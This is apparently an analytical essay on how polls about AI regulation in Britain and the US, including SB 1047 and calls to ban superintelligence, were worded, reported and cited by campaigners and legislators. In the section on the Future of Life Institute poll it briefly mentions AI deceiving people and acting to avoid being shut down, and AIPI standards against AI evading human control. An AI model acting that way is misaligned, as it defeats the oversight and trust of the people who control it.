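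TIME also gave the article a shorter headline for search engines and social media, "Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI", which attributed the view of 60% of respondents to the whole country. The technology site BGR picked up that version in *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI*, which added "Good Luck With That" to the headline and treated human-level AI as only a matter of time. BGR doubted that a ban could work, but ControlAI's figures don't address that, since people may want a ban and still expect it to fail.

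Miotti told TIME that the British public was "very clear about what they want" and wanted the government to keep its promises. Before the 2024 election, Labour had pledged to regulate the most powerful AI models and put the AI Safety Institute on a legal footing. The institute tests models before their release but can't compel a company to change anything. In the poll, 74% supported making the institute a regulator, which matches Miotti's claim on this point. Miotti also said that the public wants "systems that help them, not systems that replace them". That may well be true, but none of the survey results that ControlAI or Perrigo reported measures it.

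In ControlAI's summary, "public mandate" refers to "surgical" and "targeted" regulation of the most capable systems. The poll is good evidence of public support for such regulation. Besides the support for a stronger institute, 71% backed a licensing regime and 82% backed mandatory testing of advanced models. But in British politics, a mandate normally comes from winning an election on a manifesto. Labour had won on a promise of binding regulation, which the poll shows was popular. It had not promised to ban smarter-than-human AI, so a ban had majority support in the poll but no electoral mandate.

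### Debates in Parliament

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second chamber for debates that don't end in a vote on policy. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked two members of PauseAI for helping with preparations and urged colleagues to read the group's briefing. Another MP noticed people from ControlAI in the public gallery. The transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record, contains no YouGov figures.

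Mohamed relied on experts, quoting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell along with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Mohamed also claimed that Britain had a "democratic mandate" to lead on safe AI, but cited no poll to support this. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, who also cited Hinton and Bengio, went furthest, calling for a global prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

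MPs did cite surveys. One speaker mentioned that over half of novelists fear that AI will displace their work, and Shockat Adam cited a figure for American support for a California bill. Only Labour's Anneliese Dodds cited polling on what the British public wants from regulation. She told MPs that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if it was properly regulated, a figure from a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

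The figure is well founded. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reported a sample of 3,513 UK residents and a rise from 62% in 2022. NatCen, a social research organisation, appears to have done the fieldwork, questioning people by web and telephone in October and November 2024. It drew them from a random-probability panel, which avoids the main weakness of opt-in samples, that respondents select themselves.

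Dodds quoted the finding accurately but slightly overstated it by introducing it as evidence of "public demand for regulation". A person can say that laws would make them more comfortable without demanding any. Say did the same, first reporting that regulation would increase people's comfort and then that 72% were in favour of it. Dodds then asked for mandatory evaluations of the most advanced models before release. The figures from ControlAI's poll, 82% for mandatory testing and 87% for proof of safety, would have supported this request more directly than the finding Dodds chose.

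Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a House of Lords debate on the control of advanced AI on 8 January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. According to the record published by Parallel Parliament (2026), he asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. ControlAI's polling had found 60% support for proposals similar to each of the last two requests. Fairfax mentioned neither result and instead cited the head of MI5, the Center for AI Safety's statement, and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity.

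None of the first eight speakers cited a poll. Lord Goldsmith noted that Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement. Baroness Cass quoted an Anthropic co-founder's view that companies alone should not make such decisions, and argued that if the executives were worried, everyone should be. Baroness Bennett was more sceptical and thought there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI.

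One likely reason these speeches rely more on expert warnings than on polls is that the case for a ban depends on superintelligence being dangerous, and a survey of the public is no evidence of that. Peers also don't face elections, so they have less reason than MPs to dwell on what voters think. *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, which former Defence Secretary Lord Browne wrote for the defence think tank RUSI in 2026 as he retired from the Lords, likewise cites scientists and company heads but no polls. It compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. Browne does mention having signed a call for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and "widespread public consent", so public opinion would help to decide when a ban could end.

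### Signatories and government policy

Parliamentary support for strict rules has grown since TIME reported 16 signatories. In January 2026 Lord Goldsmith referred to "numerous UK parliamentarians", many of them in the room, who had called for a prohibition on superintelligence until people know how to control it, a stronger demand than the binding regulation in the February 2025 statement. None of the sources, including Goldsmith, attributes this growth to the polls. ControlAI was also helping politicians directly over the same period, as Fairfax's thanks show, and the technology was advancing, either of which could also explain the growth.

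The government has not moved nearly as far. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to have AI "mainlined into the veins" of the nation to boost growth. Perrigo reported that Labour had repeatedly delayed its AI bill. At the December debate the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use, under existing laws such as those on data protection, equality and online safety. Dodds had asked for a timetable for an AI bill, but Narayan declined to "speculate on legislation". Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer said the Technology Secretary had suggested there would be no generally applicable AI law in this Parliament.

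Among respondents, 74% wanted the institute now called the AI Security Institute to become a regulator. According to Browne's RUSI article, it still evaluates companies' models on a voluntary basis.

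## Polls in American fights over AI laws and superintelligence

California's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to test for catastrophic risks and take precautions against them. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. By then, supporters and opponents had both published polls on the bill, with support ranging from 28% to 78%.

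### How pollsters described SB 1047

Three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill, and two of them paid for polls. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned the first, as Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect. In May, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) put support at 77% among 800 likely voters. In September, another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, hired YouGov to poll registered voters nationwide, and 78% supported the bill.

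YouGov used almost the same description of the bill as Binder. Both told respondents that it would require companies to test their most powerful new systems before release and to add "reasonable safeguards" to any that could cause catastrophic harm, for example by shutting down the power grid. Neither pollster gave the case against the bill.

Binder contacted people from the voter file by phone, email and text, while YouGov used its opt-in panel. The results were only a point apart, so the panel probably did little to distort YouGov's figure. The other polls show that the wording matters more.

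| Poll (2024) | Backer | Who answered | Case against the bill? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | No | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Yes, with the case for | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | Yes, without the case for | 28% | 46% |
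| YouGov, September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 US registered voters | No | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | AIPI | 1,018 likely California voters | Yes, with the case for | 62% | 25% |

YouGov also asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, this time without a "not sure" option. According to Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), 80% chose "sign it", and the group put that number in the headline of its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Dropping "not sure" raised opposition from 12% to 20% but support by only two points. The one-sided description is a more serious weakness than the missing option.

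The Chamber of Commerce's poll was one-sided in the other direction. Rosenblatt, who ran it for Bold Decision, first told respondents that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs, then that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called this a "manipulative push poll question", meaning one designed to change opinions instead of measuring them, and said it described "a made-up bill". The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill. Wiener's argument was stronger, because a small startup does not spend $100 million training a model.

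The sponsors' polls had a milder version of the same fault. Respondents heard about frightening dangers but not about costs, and by September the polls' description of the bill was no longer quite accurate. YouGov told respondents that the attorney general could hold a company accountable for failing to test. According to The American Prospect, the attorney general could sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

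AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) presented both sides. The opposing case was that the bill would harm innovation, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. It also accused supporters of "fear mongering", which is more a criticism of them than an argument against the bill. A Democratic strategist with no role in the campaign told Lovely that AIPI's wording was "a much fairer question" than the Chamber's.

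Support in AIPI's polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% later that month, then fell to 62% in the poll that AIPI wrote with Ball, a critic of the bill. That poll's wording included the argument that harming open-source AI would hurt competition and safety research. Better counterarguments may explain the lower figure, although chance could account for much of an eight-point difference between samples of this size. The 62% is the best single estimate of what Californians thought after a short briefing. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account sympathetic to the bill, quotes that result and leaves out the sponsors' higher ones.

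A 2025 survey by Carnegie California, which had not sponsored the bill, also found support for the bill's central idea. Californians wanted the government to require safety tests of the most advanced systems, with only a small gap between the parties.

### How the bill's supporters used the polls

When the bill went to Newsom, Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support", without giving a figure or naming a pollster. "Overwhelming" fits 77% better than 59% or 62%, but "bipartisan" is reasonably accurate, since even in AIPI's July poll Republicans favoured the bill by 44% to 33%.

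Wiener's office added that technology workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. The evidence for this was thin. The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* had reported 64% support among tech workers in July, against 59% among all voters. Even if 200 of the 1,000 respondents had worked in technology, the margin of error for that group would have been about seven points, which is larger than the five-point gap. The office repeated both claims after the veto in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

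Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, said that "the vast majority of Californians" supported the bill. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), published by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, went further. It counted "77% of California voters" as part of the "broad bipartisan coalition" behind the bill, alongside labour unions and employees of AI companies. But those voters had only answered a question about a proposal four months earlier, before the legislature amended the bill. AIPI's 62% figure was two weeks old at the time and came from a much better question.

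The Future of Life Institute promoted AIPI's July poll in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), where its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argued that the 59% confirmed how little effect a "disinformation effort" against the bill had had. A single poll can't show that, because measuring a campaign's effect requires asking the same question before and after it.

Lawmakers did not always follow the polls either. In early August, AIPI polled Californians on changes to SB 1047 proposed by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported that 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would oversee developers, and 16% wanted to remove it. Wiener removed the division from the bill on 15 August, ten days after the poll closed.

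### "Four in five Americans"

In the Westminster Hall debate of 10 December 2025, the British MP Shockat Adam cited SB 1047 as a warning. According to Parallel Parliament, he said "intense lobbying" had killed the bill despite support from "four in five Americans", along with engineers, scientists and safety experts.

Adam didn't name a source, but the figure almost certainly comes from the YouGov poll that Economic Security Project Action paid for. That poll was national and its result was 80%, whereas the other SB 1047 polls covered only California.

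Others left out details when they repeated the number. The group's press release described the respondents as registered voters and disclosed that the group was a co-sponsor. In *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Brice (2024) wrote for Fortune that "a YouGov poll" had found support from nearly 80% of voters nationally, and did not mention who paid for it. In *Californians want controls on AI*, Lovely (2024) wrote "80% of Americans" in The Guardian instead of registered voters, but did say that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted the polls, and pointed to the 62% as a check on them. Adam's version mentions neither the sponsor nor the 62%.

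Swapping "registered voters" for "Americans" probably makes little difference to the number. Adam's statement would have misled listeners more about what the respondents knew, because it sounds as though they had taken a side in the dispute. Most Americans outside California are unlikely to have followed a bill in Sacramento, so YouGov measured their reaction to a favourable paragraph about it.

### Blocking state laws

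Since 2025, the federal debate has been about whether Congress should stop states from passing their own AI laws. Campaigners against such a ban have used polls heavily, but the polls they aimed most directly at Congress were not from YouGov or AIPI.

Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports a survey of 1,022 voters about a provision in the 2025 budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Overall, 59% opposed the provision, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. In June 2026 an advocacy group published polls from the home districts of two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) cites these polls against the pair's bill to block state laws on the development of AI models.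 District polls are harder for members of Congress to dismiss than national ones because they survey the voters who decide their seats.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, only 16% of likely voters wanted to stop states from making their own AI rules. Another 50% thought states should be free to make them until a federal law is in place, and 20% thought states should keep that power indefinitely. The institute combines the last two groups to report that 70% want states to keep some authority. But people who want states to act until Congress does may be content for federal rules to replace state ones. Adding them to the 16% gives 66% who might accept federal control once Congress has written real rules. The survey is strong evidence that voters oppose blocking state laws without replacing them, but much weaker evidence that they oppose federal rules that override state ones.

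All of these figures reached lawmakers through press releases and reports. It is less clear how often members of Congress or hearing witnesses have themselves quoted YouGov or AIPI.

### The Future of Life Institute's two 64% figures

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence, with signatories including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. It released a poll of 2,000 US adults at the same time. Bryson Gillette, not YouGov, conducted the poll between 29 September and 5 October.

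Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the figure 64% for two findings, one of which is the share of respondents who thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or wait until it is safe. According to *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* in Transformer, an AI news site, 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Transformer also disclosed that the institute is a donor to its publisher.

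The combined 64% matches the institute's position fairly well, because its statement also allows for lifting the prohibition one day. It does not show that 64% want a permanent ban. The institute obscures this in one passage by saying that 64% think superhuman AI must wait for "scientific agreement" and then adding "or should never be developed at all", as if the 64% did not already include the people who gave the second answer. "Scientific agreement" also resembles the statement's demand for scientific consensus, whereas the poll answer referred only to confirming that the technology was safe.

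In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a reasonably balanced, if dramatic, description of superhuman AI. They read that proponents expected "enormous benefits", that critics warned of "extreme risks", and that many researchers thought such AI might arrive within months or weeks of expert-level AI.

Among people who scored well on a test about current AI, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. The test partly selected respondents who already thought AI was dangerous, because it gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. The gap therefore may not mean that opposition grows with understanding.

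The other 64% figure is the share of respondents who supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Bryson Gillette listed the pause as one of several approaches and let people support as many as they liked. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both that and an immediate pause, although the two are incompatible if taken literally. Regulating AI "like software" also got more support than the pause. Many respondents seem to have supported any approach that sounded careful.

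The institute cites YouGov on the same page, using a March 2025 poll in which 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. That is well below the 46% YouGov found in April 2023 and the 45% it found in spring 2026, so concern has varied more than those two figures suggest. To its credit, the institute quoted a low number, but it was wrong to call YouGov's findings "similar" to its own. In the institute's poll, 66% rated extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and people can think that without being worried that extinction will happen.

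### Standards, bans and the case for a pause

In its June 2026 survey, AIPI asked respondents to choose between AI policies. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. No regulation was the only alternative that the ban beat.

The proposed ban is effectively a pause, so the 21% weakens the claim that the public wants one. It suggests that much of the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll came from people who would accept a pause but would prefer rules. The 2024 polls fit this reading. In AIPI's July survey, 60% of Californians thought SB 1047 was "just right" and only 25% thought it was not aggressive enough, although the bill would not have halted anything.

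AIPI found the same pattern with data centres. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was allowing one with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

Advocates of a pause can reasonably answer that AIPI described the standards as measures to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. A voter who believed this description had no reason to choose the ban, because the standards would already have removed the danger. PauseAI argues that nobody yet knows how to write standards that would do this. AIPI did not ask voters what they would want if the standards couldn't work.

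Another result from the survey gives this answer some support. AIPI asked voters whether they agreed or disagreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, and 82% agreed. People tend to agree with statements, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, at least 48% must have both agreed with this and preferred standards to a ban. These voters may see proof of control as one of the standards. Under such a rule, developers who could not provide that proof could not build smarter-than-human AI, which is what the Future of Life Institute wants, but they could still build many systems more powerful than today's.

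The polls therefore support the claim that most Americans would accept stopping dangerous AI if the alternative were to leave it unregulated, but they don't show that most Americans prefer a pause to regulation.

### How much voters care

In AIPI's July 2024 survey, more people supported SB 1047 (59%) than thought Newsom should sign it (52%) or their representatives should vote for it (47%). The share who were unsure was 22% on the first question, 34% on the second and 38% on the third. In the same survey, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported the bill, 16% said they would be less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference.

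Even the 38% is probably too high, because AIPI had just asked a dozen questions about the bill and people weigh many issues when they vote. In Binder's poll, 61% called AI safety rules a "very important" priority for California, but this isn't clear evidence of greater interest because the poll, like ControlAI's British question about the importance of AI, offered no comparison with other issues. AIPI's summary of its 2026 survey reports that 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, but not how important the issue was to them compared with others.

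In the release for its poll with Ball, the AI Policy Institute admitted, as it had at its launch, that AI had low salience, and said this was because the technology had so far had only moderate effects. On this view, voters will start to care as AI changes their lives, and politicians who act early will have the majority on their side. That may be right, but it was still a forecast when Newsom had to decide in September 2024.

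The bill's supporters blamed the veto on lobbying. Lovely pointed to opposition from Google, Meta and OpenAI and to lobbyists with close ties to Newsom. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. If lobbying did lead to the veto, the bill's low salience among voters would help explain why. The companies cared a great deal about SB 1047, and a governor who sided with them had little to fear from voters who supported the bill but would not change their vote over it.
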